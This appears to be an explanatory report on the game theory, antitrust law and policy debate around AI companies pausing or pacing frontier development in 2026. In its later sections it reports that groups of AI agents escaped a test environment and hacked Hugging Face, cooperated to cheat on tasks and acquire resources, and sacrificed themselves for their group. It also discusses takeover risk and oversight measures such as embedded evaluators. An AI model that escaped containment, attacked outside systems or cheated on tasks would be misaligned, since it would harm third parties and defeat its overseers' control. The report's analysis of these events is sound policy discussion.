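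AI companies could use their models internally for financial trading, an industry that one forum writer estimates earns about $200 billion a year. This might work better if every company stopped training than if only one did, because rivals couldn't train better models. But several companies already have similar models. If two of them find the same underpriced asset, they compete to buy it, its price rises sooner, and together they make less than one would have made alone.

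thomaaaskirk suggests another reason to keep the best model internal, which is that it could help build the next one. That reason disappears in a full halt. A company with a stronger unreleased model would then have more reason to sell it, and could stay ahead of cheaper competitors for a few more months.

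## Why no company wants to stop first, and what an agreement would need

A company would probably do better if all its rivals halted too than if it halted alone, but it might earn the most by continuing to train after they had stopped. At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, an interviewer asked Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind whether he would advocate a pause if he knew every competitor would pause too. "I think so," he said. Amodei said he would prefer that as well, but that an enforceable agreement would be very hard to get.

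### What two companies earn by stopping or continuing

Suppose two companies like the one in Amodei's example each make a profit of $50 billion a year while both train new models. If both stop, each saves $50 billion on research but loses $40 billion because prices fall by about 27%, so each makes $60 billion. If only one stops, it loses customers to its rival's better models, so its profit falls to $20 billion and its rival's rises to $90 billion. These figures are invented annual averages for the next several years.

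| Yearly profit of A and B ($ billion) | B stops | B continues |
|---|---|---|
| **A stops** | A 60, B 60 | A 20, B 90 |
| **A continues** | A 90, B 20 | A 50, B 50 |

A makes $30 billion more by continuing, whatever B does. B is in the same position, so both continue, and each makes $10 billion less than if both had stopped. Economists call this a prisoner's dilemma. It arises whenever each company makes the most by continuing alone, less if both stop, still less if both continue, and the least by stopping alone.

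The game changes if a company that continues alone makes only $55 billion, because most customers are happy with the halted company's model and the extra sales barely cover the cost of research. Each company would then prefer to stop if the other stopped and to continue if the other continued, which makes this an assurance game, or stag hunt. Neither company has a reason to break an agreement that the other is keeping, but stopping is still risky. By stopping, A gains $5 billion if B also stops and loses $30 billion if B continues, so A should stop only if it is at least 86% sure that B will too.

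If a collective halt cut prices by more than a third, each company would lose more money than it saved, so neither would have a financial reason to join one, even if the agreement were perfectly enforceable.

### How a shared risk of catastrophe changes the game

Now suppose training stronger models carries a yearly risk, p, of a catastrophe that wipes out both companies' profits. The risk is the same whether one company trains or both do, and it disappears if both stop.

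If B continues, A can't reduce the risk by stopping, so it still does better by continuing. If B stops, A has to compare a safe $60 billion with a risky $90 billion. A company that cares only about this year's profit would stop when p is above one third. If it also counts an extra loss of D billion dollars from a catastrophe, it would stop when

p > 30 / (90 + D)

| Extra loss from a catastrophe | Yearly risk above which each company would stop if the other did |
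|---|---|
| None | 33% |
| $210 billion | 10% |
| $510 billion | 5% |
| $2.9 trillion | 1% |

The extra loss could represent future profits, or the value the company's leaders place on their own lives and everyone else's. Above the threshold, the prisoner's dilemma becomes an assurance game, in which each company prefers to stop if the other does. The higher the risk, the less sure a company needs to be that its rival will stop. With an extra loss of $510 billion and a 10% risk, A should stop if it thinks B is at least about 50% likely to stop.

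Writers on AI forums have used similar calculations to argue that the AI race isn't a prisoner's dilemma. One considers a winner-take-all race and finds that a 10% risk of catastrophe is enough to create an assurance game if a catastrophe would be nine times as bad as winning would be good. If it would be 99 times as bad, a 1% risk is enough. The writer points out that Amodei and Elon Musk of SpaceX have both put the risk at 10% or more. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) also presents the case for racing as a prisoner's dilemma but disputes it, arguing that people overestimate the benefits of winning and that racing makes opponents more likely to race.

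Critics of this argument reply that the benefits of very capable AI may be larger than assumed. It might bring treatments that extend life by decades, and someone who would otherwise die of old age could rationally accept a lot of risk to get them sooner.

The companies may also disagree about the risk, which is a bigger problem. Suppose both count an extra loss of $510 billion, but A puts the yearly risk at 10% and B puts it at 1%. B is still in a prisoner's dilemma and will continue whatever A does. A knows this, so it continues as well. Polborn (2025), in *Competitive development of dangerous technologies*, reaches a similar result with a formal model. In the model, every competitor takes the same level of risk, and only the preferences of the most reckless one determine which levels can last.

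*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) describes a "suicide region", in which competition drives companies to develop AI as fast as possible even though they expect to lose by doing so. The invented companies can also be in this region. With a 10% risk and an extra loss of $510 billion, each expects to lose $6 billion a year if both continue, but A would lose $33 billion by stopping alone.

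That conclusion assumes that one company stopping alone does nothing for safety. If A's stopping cut the yearly risk of catastrophe from 4% to 2%, and A counted a catastrophe as a $2.9 trillion loss, A would do better to stop even if B continued.

The executives' remarks at the World Economic Forum fit an assurance game better than a prisoner's dilemma. They are weak evidence, though, because an executive gives up nothing by promising to stop if everyone else does.

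### When companies would stop without an agreement

In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) study when two companies would stop by themselves. Each company develops its technology at a fixed speed until it stops for good. It then keeps earning from the technology it has, but its rival's further progress erodes that income. The risk of disaster depends on the more advanced company's technology and disappears once both companies have stopped. A disaster permanently ends both companies' profits.

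In the model's first case, companies see each other stop immediately. A company keeps going while further development raises its profit faster than the risk of disaster reduces its chance of surviving to collect that profit. Eventually the risk becomes so high that a company would stop even if its rival's technology were frozen. At that point, each company knows that if it stops, the other will stop too, so neither goes further. The companies may stop earlier, but they always go at least as far as a monopolist would.

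In one of their examples, the market grows 30% a year and the risk of disaster rises steadily. (Their models don't specify a unit of time, so this report assumes years.) If customers don't care whose technology is better, both companies stop after about one year, when the risk is 26% a year. If a one-year lead would win 73% of the market, they can continue for about three and a half years, until the risk reaches 55% a year.

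Companies that care only about profit will therefore accept enormous risks when their products are improving quickly. Anthropic's revenue grew 47% in its slow third quarter of 2026. If half of that growth came from developing better models, development was raising revenue by about 21% a quarter. By this rule, the company would continue development until the chance of disaster reached about 18% a quarter. Its managers would presumably stop much earlier because they care about more than revenue.

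Fudenberg and Koh then suppose that each company learns that its rival has stopped only after a random delay. During the delay, the company that stopped loses income while the risk of disaster continues. If the average delay is long enough, both companies may race until a disaster happens. If it is shorter, they always stop eventually, but each tries to wait for the other to stop first, so development overshoots the earlier limit. The expected overshoot is roughly proportional to the average delay.

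When the risk of disaster is constant, the longest average delay that still rules out endless racing is

(λ − α + β) / (rα)

Here λ is the rate of disaster, α the rate at which a company's own progress raises its profit, β the rate at which its rival's progress lowers it, and r the discount rate. In the paper's example, λ is 1, α is 0.5, β is 0.25 and r is 0.1, which gives a limit of 15 years. The limit is long because disaster would arrive after only a year on average, which makes stopping attractive even if the rival takes years to notice.

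In this example, distrust is a bigger obstacle to stopping than delay. Each company now thinks its rival might be the kind of company that never stops. If each believes there is about an 8% chance that the other is willing to stop, faster detection has a surprising effect.

| Average time to detect that a rival has stopped | What can happen when each company gives an 8% chance that its rival is willing to stop |
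|---|---|
| More than about 2.3 years | Both may stop at once, or both may race until disaster |
| About 7 months to 2.3 years | Both race until disaster |
| Less than about 7 months | Both may stop at once, and endless racing is no longer guaranteed |

Faster detection makes it safer to stop first, because a willing rival follows sooner. But it also means a company loses less by racing until it has proof that its rival has stopped. In the middle row, waiting for proof is too tempting, and stopping first is still too dangerous. Greater trust solves most of this problem. If each company thinks there is a 50% chance that its rival is willing to stop, and detection takes six months on average, the chance that two willing companies race forever is at most 0.7%.

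The paper assumes that both companies keep their profits after they stop, although a price war might destroy those profits. In this example, stopping together is worth ten years of current profit, compared with 1.2 years for racing, so profits could fall by up to 88% before racing became the better choice.

### When companies can slow down and speed up again

Few companies would want to commit to stopping permanently. In Fudenberg and Koh's *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), two companies can slow down, pause or restart at any time. Safety research advances at a fixed speed, slower than the companies can develop their models, and the risk of disaster begins when the best model gets ahead of safety research. Pacing means developing models only as fast as safety research advances.

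Let g be the speed of safety research as a fraction of the fastest possible speed of development. The outcome depends on how the risk of racing compares with two cutoffs.

| Risk of racing | Stable outcome in the model |
|---|---|
| Below (1 − g)(α − β) | Only racing |
| Between (1 − g)(α − β) and (1 − g)α | Either racing or pacing |
| Above (1 − g)α | Pacing is stable and unrestrained racing isn't |

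When α is 2, β is 1 and safety research moves at half the speed of development, the cutoffs are 0.5 and 1. If safety research moves at 90% of that speed, they fall to 0.1 and 0.2. Faster safety research therefore makes restraint easier to sustain, because companies that keep pace with it give up less growth.

Even a small loss from slowing down first can keep a company racing. In one example from the middle row, a leading company that slows down while its rival races earns 1.5% less than if it had raced too. It therefore races, even though both companies would earn more if both slowed down.

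Pacing is also harder to sustain when companies hide their best models. A company that develops a model internally for months can build a lead before its rival notices and responds. Fudenberg and Koh suggest letting outside evaluators, such as the research organisation METR, track unreleased models. This would shorten the delay, but companies would still race at very low levels of risk, even with complete transparency.

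### A race to be first

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) studies a different kind of competition, in which companies race to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do a wide range of intellectual work at least as well as people. Each company divides limited resources between speed, which improves its chance of being first, and safety, which lowers the risk of catastrophe.

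When the same resources are spread over more companies, the industry devotes more of them to speed, so AGI arrives sooner and is more dangerous. Once there are enough companies, each one races even though it expects AGI to do it more harm than good. In the University of Chicago's *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety*, Dziuda explains that a catastrophe would affect a company whether or not it had taken part, so the company "may as well participate" and hope to win.

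A company can sometimes escape this by credibly committing to develop its models more slowly and safely. According to the Harris School of Public Policy (2026), where two of the researchers work, its competitors should then slow down as well, which can leave all of them better off. In the payoff table above, B continues whatever A does, but in the Chicago model, B has less need for speed once A has visibly slowed down, so it can spend more on safety.

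A commitment to stop training frontier models has to be hard to reverse. A company might sign a contract that gives an outside evaluator the power to block a training run, or sell some of its research machines to a buyer that isn't a rival. A press release wouldn't be enough, because the company could publish one and carry on as before.

In Polborn's earlier model, unlike the later one, the danger is greatest with two competitors, because a small advantage is less likely to decide the outcome when there are many. If the prize is small compared with the harm of a catastrophe, the pressure to take risks falls by roughly two thirds as the number of competitors rises from two to ten. The models differ partly because every competitor in the earlier one ends up with a product to sell, whereas those in the later one compete to be first. AI companies today both sell products and compete to be first,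 so theory gives little guidance on whether an industry with fewer companies would be safer.

### What an agreement would need

An agreement has to make each company fairly sure that its rivals will stop, and make cheating unprofitable. In an essay published by the Anthropic Institute in 2026, Anthropic said it expected to slow down or pause if other developers near the frontier verifiably did the same. *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (Felstead, 2026) sets out the company's conditions. Several well-resourced developers in several countries would have to stop under the same conditions and check that the others had stopped. They would also have to agree on what starts the pause, what ends it and who decides.

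An agreement would have to include every company that could soon catch up. One that left out Chinese developers might protect its members' lead for only a few months. It would also depend on its most reckless participant. In 2023, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with dangerous technologies, asked all AI developers to pause their largest training runs for six months. Tens of thousands of people signed its letter, but no company paused. Felstead says this was because none could be confident the others would follow.

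**What has to stop.** Limiting the size of final training runs would leave large loopholes. A cap of 10²⁶ operations, for example, would have allowed most of the Claude models released in 2026. Limiting total research compute would also restrict experiments, but companies would then argue about whether work on cheaper inference counted as research. The researchers Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett have proposed testing models for dangerous abilities and pausing only when one fails. Developers of similar models would also pause until someone had fixed the problem. This would interrupt a company's business much less than a full halt, but also save it much less money.

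Inspectors verifying an agreement could probably detect a very large data centre, but they would find it harder to tell what its machines were doing. Companies can use the same chips for research and for serving customers, and reinforcement learning consists largely of generating text, as inference does. Inspectors would need access to the companies' records and staff, which might reveal trade secrets. *Strategic Preemption* warns that verification slows a race during development but can make its final stage less stable.

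**Penalties.** In the original payoff table, a company gains $30 billion for each year it cheats undetected. If inspectors catch half of all cheating, the penalty has to be more than $60 billion for each year of cheating to deter it.

The simplest penalty is for rivals to resume training. If that returned everyone to $50 billion a year, a cheater would gain $30 billion a year until its rivals found out, then lose $10 billion a year for good. At a discount rate of 10%, cheating would pay only if it stayed secret for more than about three years. At 50%, which might be more realistic for companies that doubt today's profits will last, nine months of secrecy would be enough.

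This threat works only if the other companies can restart. After a full halt of a year or two, many of their researchers will have left. A company that paces its development or trains on a constant budget keeps its researchers and can speed up quickly. A milder agreement might therefore be easier to enforce than a full halt.

### Why an agreement could break antitrust law

In the payoff table, two rivals agree to stop improving their products and each earns $10 billion more a year. Customers get worse models than they would have had, which is the kind of harm antitrust law exists to prevent.

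Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main US law against cartels, prohibits agreements that restrain trade. Courts judge most agreements between competitors under the "rule of reason", weighing their benefits against their harms. They treat a few kinds as illegal "per se", whatever the reasons for them. Felstead explains that agreements to limit output are a classic example, and a coordinated pause is, in form, an agreement to stop developing and releasing products.

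The legal risk of a pause depends on how it is arranged. If each company decides for itself to pause, there is little legal risk because there is no agreement, but each company has to worry about going first. If each signs a separate contract with an independent auditor who can order pauses, the arrangement is easier to defend, though one company's failed test could still restrict another's output. A formal agreement among the companies is the riskiest. Felstead points out that the features that make a pause work, such as firm commitments, verification and penalties, also help to prove that an illegal agreement exists.

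Safety may not be a valid defence even under the rule of reason. An association of engineers once defended its ban on competitive bidding by arguing that price competition would lead to dangerous work. The Supreme Court rejected this as a "frontal assault" on the basic policy of the Sherman Act. Felstead thinks a court might be more sympathetic to AI companies, because a catastrophe would mostly harm people who had no part in any sale. But a company's lawyers also have to consider years of litigation, damages of three times the loss, and state attorneys general who don't have to follow federal policy.

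Felstead (2025) warned in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* that fear of antitrust cases could discourage useful cooperation, including joint safety testing. An earlier Lawfare article suggested that Congress could protect such cooperation, perhaps by copying an existing antitrust exemption that lets companies share information about cyberattacks. An exemption for sharing test results is much easier to justify than one for a pause, because sharing results restricts output much less.

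### The dispute over an exemption

On September 12, 2026, Amodei published an essay urging AI companies to coordinate the pace of frontier development. Sam Altman, Musk and Hassabis publicly agreed the same day. *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Huamani, 2026) reports that Amodei had anticipated that coordination could raise antitrust problems and suggested that the government mediate talks between the companies "or at least enable" them.

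David Sacks, who chairs President Trump's council of science and technology advisers, replied that companies that wanted to slow down should do so without asking for anything in return. He told them to stop pretending that the government had to suspend antitrust law "so you can form a cartel" (Constantin, 2026, *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*). He argued that market pressure and product liability, which makes companies pay for harm their products cause, already discipline them. He also questioned METR's independence.

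Sacks wrote that the easiest way not to build superintelligence was for the companies to agree not to build it. But Section 1 restricts such agreements between rivals. If he meant that each company should decide separately, that would be legal, but they would still face the problem in the payoff table. His argument about liability is more promising, because a company that expects to pay for the harm it causes has less to gain by continuing. *Strategic Preemption* finds that well-designed liability can discourage unsafe releases even when the risk is existential. But a company can't pay more than it owns, so liability alone may be a weak deterrent against the largest disasters.

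Senators had already tried that year to give AI companies a narrow antitrust exemption before the companies made their request (Gold, 2026, *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*).

On September 18, four subscribers to ChatGPT, Claude, Grok and Gemini sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceX's AI division. They argue that the companies agreed to slow down and that this will make paid subscriptions less valuable. As evidence, they cite the public statements of September 12 and a July statement in which senior employees of several AI companies described the pressure against slowing down alone. They don't object to a company deciding on its own to slow down, or to companies asking the government for regulation, according to Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026). Executives who praise the same proposal in public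 haven't necessarily agreed to anything, so the plaintiffs may struggle to prove an agreement.

Regulators were also suspicious. Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield* reported that Andrew Ferguson, chair of the Federal Trade Commission, doubted the sincerity of companies that wanted both more safety regulation and an antitrust exemption. In October, after the companies had asked Congress and regulators for a broad exemption, Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* described the administration's view that they were trying to protect themselves from competition. Hanley and Rao's Washington Monthly article, *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (2026), called the request a ruse and proposed a way to structure safety talks until Washington provided better leadership.

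The companies' motives are hard to judge from the request, because an honest company and a cynical one could both make it. Bueno de Mesquita told the University of Chicago that companies may support common rules to reduce the pressure to neglect safety to keep up with rivals. But the same rules could protect profits by keeping competitors out. A better test is whether the companies would accept a pause whose terms they didn't control, or one that prevented them from raising prices while it lasted.

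The argument continued into November, when the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) asked contributors whether existing law could already distinguish real safety cooperation from collusion. The answer matters most for limited cooperation. Without an exemption or new guidance from regulators, an enforceable agreement to halt training would still be a serious legal risk for any American company that signed it.

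### A private agreement compared with a law

Felstead thinks the cleanest solution is for Congress to require companies to stop development when their models pass specified thresholds. Companies that obey a law aren't conspiring with one another, so most of the antitrust problem would disappear. He thinks Congress is unlikely to pass such a law soon.

| | Private agreement | Legal requirement |
|---|---|---|
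| Who has to comply | Companies that sign | Every company the law covers |
| Antitrust risk in the US | High without an exemption | Low |
| Who sets the terms | The companies | Legislators and regulators |
| Main penalty for cheating | Rivals resume training | Fines or court orders |
| Foreign developers | They can sign if they want to | Their own governments would have to act |
| Time needed | Possibly weeks | Probably much longer |

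A law can also change the payoffs directly. If a government reliably imposed a fine of $40 billion a year on any company that continued training, A would make $50 billion by continuing alone and $60 billion by stopping with B. If B broke the law and continued, A would make $10 billion by continuing and $20 billion by stopping. A would therefore make more by stopping, whatever B did, and wouldn't need to trust B.

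The companies could write the same fine into a private contract. But a US court would be unlikely to enforce a penalty for breaking an illegal agreement, and a company that cheated would have every reason to argue that the agreement was illegal.

A private agreement might still have an advantage across borders, because American and Chinese companies could sign the same contract, while an American law can't make a Chinese company stop training. But the companies would have trouble enforcing the contract, and each government might object to its leading developers promising a foreign rival that they would slow down. A halt in both countries would probably need matching laws, with inspections that both governments trusted. The US government could start by letting the companies discuss testing and verification under supervision, while leaving the decision to halt to legislators.

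## The arguments for and against slowing or halting frontier development

Whether governments should require a halt depends much more on how dangerous frontier development is than on whether AI companies can afford to stop. The companies' finances still matter, though, because companies will resist a rule that would ruin them, and critics suspect that some want a slowdown for commercial reasons.

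### Pacing, a pause and a halt

People who talk about slowing AI may mean any of three proposals. Under pacing, companies keep training new models but improve them more slowly. In a temporary pause, they stop frontier training for a fixed time or until they meet some condition, such as better security. In an indefinite halt, they stop frontier training with no planned end.

| Proposal | What would end it | Likely effect on research spending |
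|---|---|---|
| Pacing | A judgment that the risks are small enough | Falls slightly, or moves towards safety work |
| Temporary pause | A date or a condition | Falls somewhat, but companies keep researchers and machines ready to restart |
| Indefinite halt | A decision to allow frontier training again | Falls by most of its former level, once contracts allow |

Only an indefinite halt would save a company most of its research costs. A company that expects to resume in six months has to keep paying the researchers it will need then.

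The best-known call for a pause is the Future of Life Institute's 2023 letter, which asked for six months and persuaded no company to stop. Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) argues that a pause made little sense then, because the models were too weak for researchers to learn much about dangerous behaviour from them. He compares studying those models to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He thinks researchers can learn a great deal from today's models.

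### Amodei's two essays

Amodei published that essay on September 12, 2026, and gave two reasons for wanting to slow down. The first was that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, mainly because AI systems were doing more of the work of building their successors, which researchers call recursive self-improvement (RSI). The second was an incident in July, when a group of OpenAI's agents (models that carry out long tasks by themselves) broke out of a test environment and hacked the AI platform Hugging Face, as Wheatley (2026) recounts in *Sam Altman and Elon Musk back Dario Amodei's call to slow down*. The damage was small, but Amodei fears that within 6 to 12 months, a more capable group could hijack computers across the whole internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

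He proposed three steps. First, each frontier company would give outside evaluators roughly the access its employees have, so they could check its safety practices. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress, with their governments' help. Finally, democratic governments would try to reach an understanding with authoritarian ones, as far as it could be verified. Anthropic immediately committed to giving evaluators this access, without waiting for its rivals.

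Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published on November 30, 2026, outlined a law based on five principles. According to Parekh, the law would apply only to companies at or near the frontier.

- Companies would assess the risks whenever they began training a frontier model or using it internally, and would disclose serious incidents.
- Government agencies or licensed outsiders would test the models, and the government could block a release or a training run.
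- Outside evaluators would work inside every frontier company.
- A speed limit would prevent full RSI, in which models build their own successors without human involvement or understanding.
- Companies could not train or deploy models above certain levels of capability unless safety and security had improved to match.

The newest idea is a speed limit, under which a company that trains a significantly more capable model would wait 60 to 90 days before using it to improve future models. A government agency could lengthen the wait. Amodei wanted to draw the line somewhere between full recursive self-improvement and ordinary uses of AI in research, such as writing code to filter data.

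A few weeks earlier, *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing* (annawang, 2026) had described how such a rule could work. The company would send an auditor a hash, a short code that identifies one version of the model. The company could then use that version only for safety testing until the waiting period ended. The wait could start at 10 days and rise to 90, since some problems take longer to show up in more capable models.

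Anthropic has adopted a 14-day version as an experiment. It also delayed pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, reports that the company wanted time to protect the model from theft and improve its alignment (getting it to act as people intend), and that no security incident had prompted the delay. Parekh lists other steps, including a pause in the general release of new frontier models until Anthropic gets better at detecting misuse. The company had already moved dozens of technical staff from improving capabilities to safety and security, and was moving over 100 more.

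Amodei still calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". He doesn't want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first, he expects the technology to bring great benefits, and he believes people can build it safely. He writes that Anthropic would stop if it ever came to believe otherwise.

### How much time a waiting period buys

In his September essay, Amodei argues that an extra year or two before models reach critical capabilities could greatly reduce the risk. His November proposals would probably add much less time. Lifland (2026) estimated their effects for the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*. Gould and Bostock (2026) used the same group's model to estimate the delay to superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*.

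| Length of wait | Delay until AI fully automates AI research | Delay until AI can do nearly all office work | Delay until superintelligence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days | 2 weeks | 4 weeks | 37 days |
| 60 days | – | – | 126 days |
| 60 to 90 days | 2 months | 3.5 to 5 months | – |

The delays are short because a company can continue its research with the last model that completed its wait, which is only slightly weaker. By this method, a delay of one year would require a wait of at least about six months, and the AI Futures Project has suggested nine. But all the figures in the table depend on one model of how AI might speed up its own development, so the agreement between the two sets of estimates isn't independent confirmation.

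Lifland estimates that Anthropic's six-week delay in pretraining postpones dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, though he thinks this figure is slightly too low. Amodei calls six weeks very substantial, because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Both could be right. Anthropic may lose ground to OpenAI without much changing when somebody builds a dangerous model, since its own research continues and its rivals haven't stopped.

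### Where other leaders stand

Altman has promised that OpenAI will accept embedded evaluators too. *Divisions emerge in the tech industry* (Huamani, 2026) quotes him as saying that pacing doesn't mean stopping, but that progress "should be slower than it otherwise could be". Three days after Amodei's first essay, the two men appeared at Dreamforce, a business software conference, where Altman warned that it was dangerous for a company to make slowing down conditional on its competitors doing the same, according to Huxiu's *三位AI巨头CEO同台辩论* (2026).

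Musk wants competitors to spend a week or two examining each other's new models before release. He thinks they would understand the technology better than officials and would have a reason to find faults. Hassabis has proposed an industry-funded standards body that would test models for threats to national security. He said the details of Amodei's plan needed work but the direction was right.

Jensen Huang, who runs the chipmaker Nvidia, opposes an industry-wide slowdown. He regards safety as an engineering problem, and says a company that doubts its product should delay it while everyone else carries on. Slashdot's *Anthropic Commits to Independent AI Evaluators, Wants Slower Development* (2026) quotes his advice to "run as fast as you can". Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, likewise thinks each company should ensure its own safety, and says companies already face significant liability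 for harm.

Huang's approach works best when the customer suffers from a faulty product and can stop buying it. But in the July incident, agents that Hugging Face hadn't bought attacked it from a test environment, so postponing a release would not have protected it.

The US government has mostly sided with Huang. President Trump sees AI as a race the United States is winning, and said the only guardrail AI needs is a strong and smart president, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *Trump insists he's not downplaying AI risk* (2026). Vice President Vance said the administration was concerned about AI, but that companies begging for regulation felt "a little bit like a bit of a Trojan horse".

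On September 29, six companies signed a one-page White House accord on safety. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) describes it as a formal version of industry self-regulation. The accord calls for outside evaluators and independent board oversight, and Trump considers it "morally binding". Amodei signed it but called it only a start.

The federal government may become more willing to regulate AI. Parekh notes that Democrats will control both houses of Congress from January 2027. Writing for the libertarian Cato Institute, Londono (2026) says in *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach* that members of the new Congress want strict rules but would have to get them past a presidential veto. He hopes the threat of a veto will produce a lighter law.

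### What people could do with more time

The main argument for slowing down is that alignment research and outside testing take time, and companies keep replacing models before anyone understands them. A slower pace would let researchers study one generation of models before using it to build the next.

This helps only if the lessons from today's models apply to much stronger ones. Lifland doubts that anyone is within a year or two of knowing how to align superintelligent AI, even with AI doing much of the safety research. By contrast, Thompson (2026), who writes the business newsletter Stratechery, says in *Frontier Overhangs* that he doesn't trust people's ability to foresee the future and has faith that humanity will work things out along the way. Amodei's case for modest pacing rests on an unproven assumption between these views, that alignment is hard enough to need extra time but easy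 enough that a year or two would make a large difference.

Recursive self-improvement makes the argument for slowing down more urgent. Jurkovic (2026), in *Orienting to 1 year AGI timelines*, puts the median date for superintelligence at perhaps early 2028 if nobody slows down. He relies partly on METR's November report on how far AI had automated research at Anthropic. If development keeps accelerating, a month of delay now gives people time they could not easily recover later.

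The best reply is that AI researchers still need computers to test their ideas. A model that produces ten times as many ideas can't run ten times as many experiments unless its owner has the machines. This is one reason Kaplan, at Anthropic itself, calls computing perhaps the most important resource for AI research. The shortage of computing might keep acceleration modest, but it is a weak reason for confidence because it might disappear if AI gets much better at choosing experiments.

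More time would also let the public decide how it wants to use AI. Amodei thinks society must have a say, and laws usually take longer to write than models take to train. But legislators might not use the extra time. In *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown*, Garekar (2026) thought significant legislation was unlikely before a major incident. Jurkovic expects so little time that he advises campaigners to concentrate on AI companies and California, and to lobby Washington mainly if something much worse than the Hugging Face attack happens. Even so, legislators would be more likely to act in time if development slowed.

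### The case for stopping altogether

Some people think pacing is far too little. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, compares AI development to driving at 90 km/h in thick fog near the edge of the Grand Canyon. He first thought Amodei wanted to slow down to 50 km/h, but revised this to 85 after reading about the 14-day wait. Häggström wants to halt development because he considers neither speed safe for a driver who can't see the edge.

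Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who wrote the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, believe superhuman AI would kill everyone no matter who built it, so it would not help if a careful company won the race. A year later, in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies: One Year Closer*, Yudkowsky, So8res (Soares's user name) and Sabien (2026) pointed to events since the book. They wrote that OpenAI's agents had begun escaping in May and hacking other companies in July, and that the company gave no proper account until the end of July. Groups of agents had also worked together to cheat on tasks and acquire resources, and some agents had sacrificed themselves for their group.

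These incidents are good evidence that developers can lose control of their models and that outsiders may hear about it late, but weaker evidence that superhuman AI would kill everyone. Amodei concludes from the same incidents that the risk depends on how carefully companies build and test their models. He thinks evaluators can foresee dangers well enough for companies to proceed slowly, like a driver in the fog Häggström describes.

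Other critics want a pause that could end. According to *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026), the alignment researcher Paul Christiano thinks AI could take over within 6 to 12 months and wants companies to pause until alignment and security are much better. Lifland would pause AI research and development as soon as possible and use the time to negotiate an international slowdown. If China proved determined to race anyway, he would resume development, but only as fast as the United States needed to avoid losing.

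Lifland's plan answers part of Amodei's objection that stopping is infeasible, because it doesn't depend on China agreeing beforehand. But it requires a US government willing to go first and a way to tell whether China is refusing a deal or bargaining hard. Every month of talks would also use up some of the American lead.

### What a delay could cost

Better models could save lives and make people richer, so slowing development would delay those benefits even if nothing else went wrong. Amodei believes AI could cure most major diseases within 5 to 10 years. His father died of a disease that doctors learned to cure a few years later.

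As a rough calculation, suppose advanced AI would eventually prevent half of the approximately 60 million deaths that occur each year. Each year of delay would then mean about 30 million more deaths, or 0.4% of the world's population. If only people alive today matter, a one-year delay is worthwhile when it reduces the chance of everyone dying by more than 0.4 percentage points. A 20-year delay would have to reduce it by about 7 points. Someone who thinks the danger is moderate could reasonably support a short pause and oppose an indefinite halt.

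That difference matters less if a short pause would turn into a long one. In *Despite the risks, this is the best chance to jump* (2026), the LessWrong writer wolajacy argues that AI progress depends on improving chips and growing investment, and that investment depends on momentum. On this view, a pause would frighten investors and the money would be hard to raise again. The world might then never get superintelligence, which wolajacy considers worse than even a moderate risk of extinction.

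This seems too pessimistic. Better methods have also driven progress, and Anthropic and Google could keep training without new investors. But wolajacy's argument is stronger against a halt of many years, because by then researchers would have found other careers and customers would have moved to cheaper models.

Many of the economic benefits don't require new models. At Dreamforce, Amodei estimated that businesses were getting only 5% to 10% of the value AI could provide even if models stopped improving. If he is right, companies could keep finding new uses for existing models during a pause. New medical treatments may depend more on better models, so delays to them are harder to make up.

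### China and other countries that keep going

If American companies slowed down and Chinese ones didn't, China might take the lead. Amodei says American models are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead. A four-month delay, about what Gould and Bostock estimate would result from a 60-day wait, would erase between a third and two thirds of that lead. A pause of one or two years would erase all of it.

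Chinese developers also learn from American models, so slowing American frontier development would probably slow them somewhat. Governments could make the American lead last longer by restricting exports of advanced chips. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, agrees with Amodei that there are ways to restrain China without racing it, and that the lead is large enough to allow reasonable precautions.

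The US and Chinese governments have shown little interest in slowing down together. *AI leaders clash over safety fears* (Martindale, 2026) reports that Chinese authorities, like Trump and Huang, dismissed the September warnings as fearmongering. In early October, Trump rejected calls to work with China on AI safety (The Star, *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety*, 2026). However, the White House had set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents, a move Amodei praised.

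The geopolitical objection is convincing against a long halt by one country, but much less convincing against a short delay. It also depends on the winner being able to control what it built. If American companies can't control a superhuman model, building it before China does wouldn't make Americans safer.

### A sudden jump when training resumes

Companies could come out of a pause with better methods and more computers than they used for their last model, which would make the next one much more capable. annawang calls the unused improvements in methods an "algorithmic overhang". For that reason, the proposed waiting period would restrict how companies use a new model but let them continue training it.

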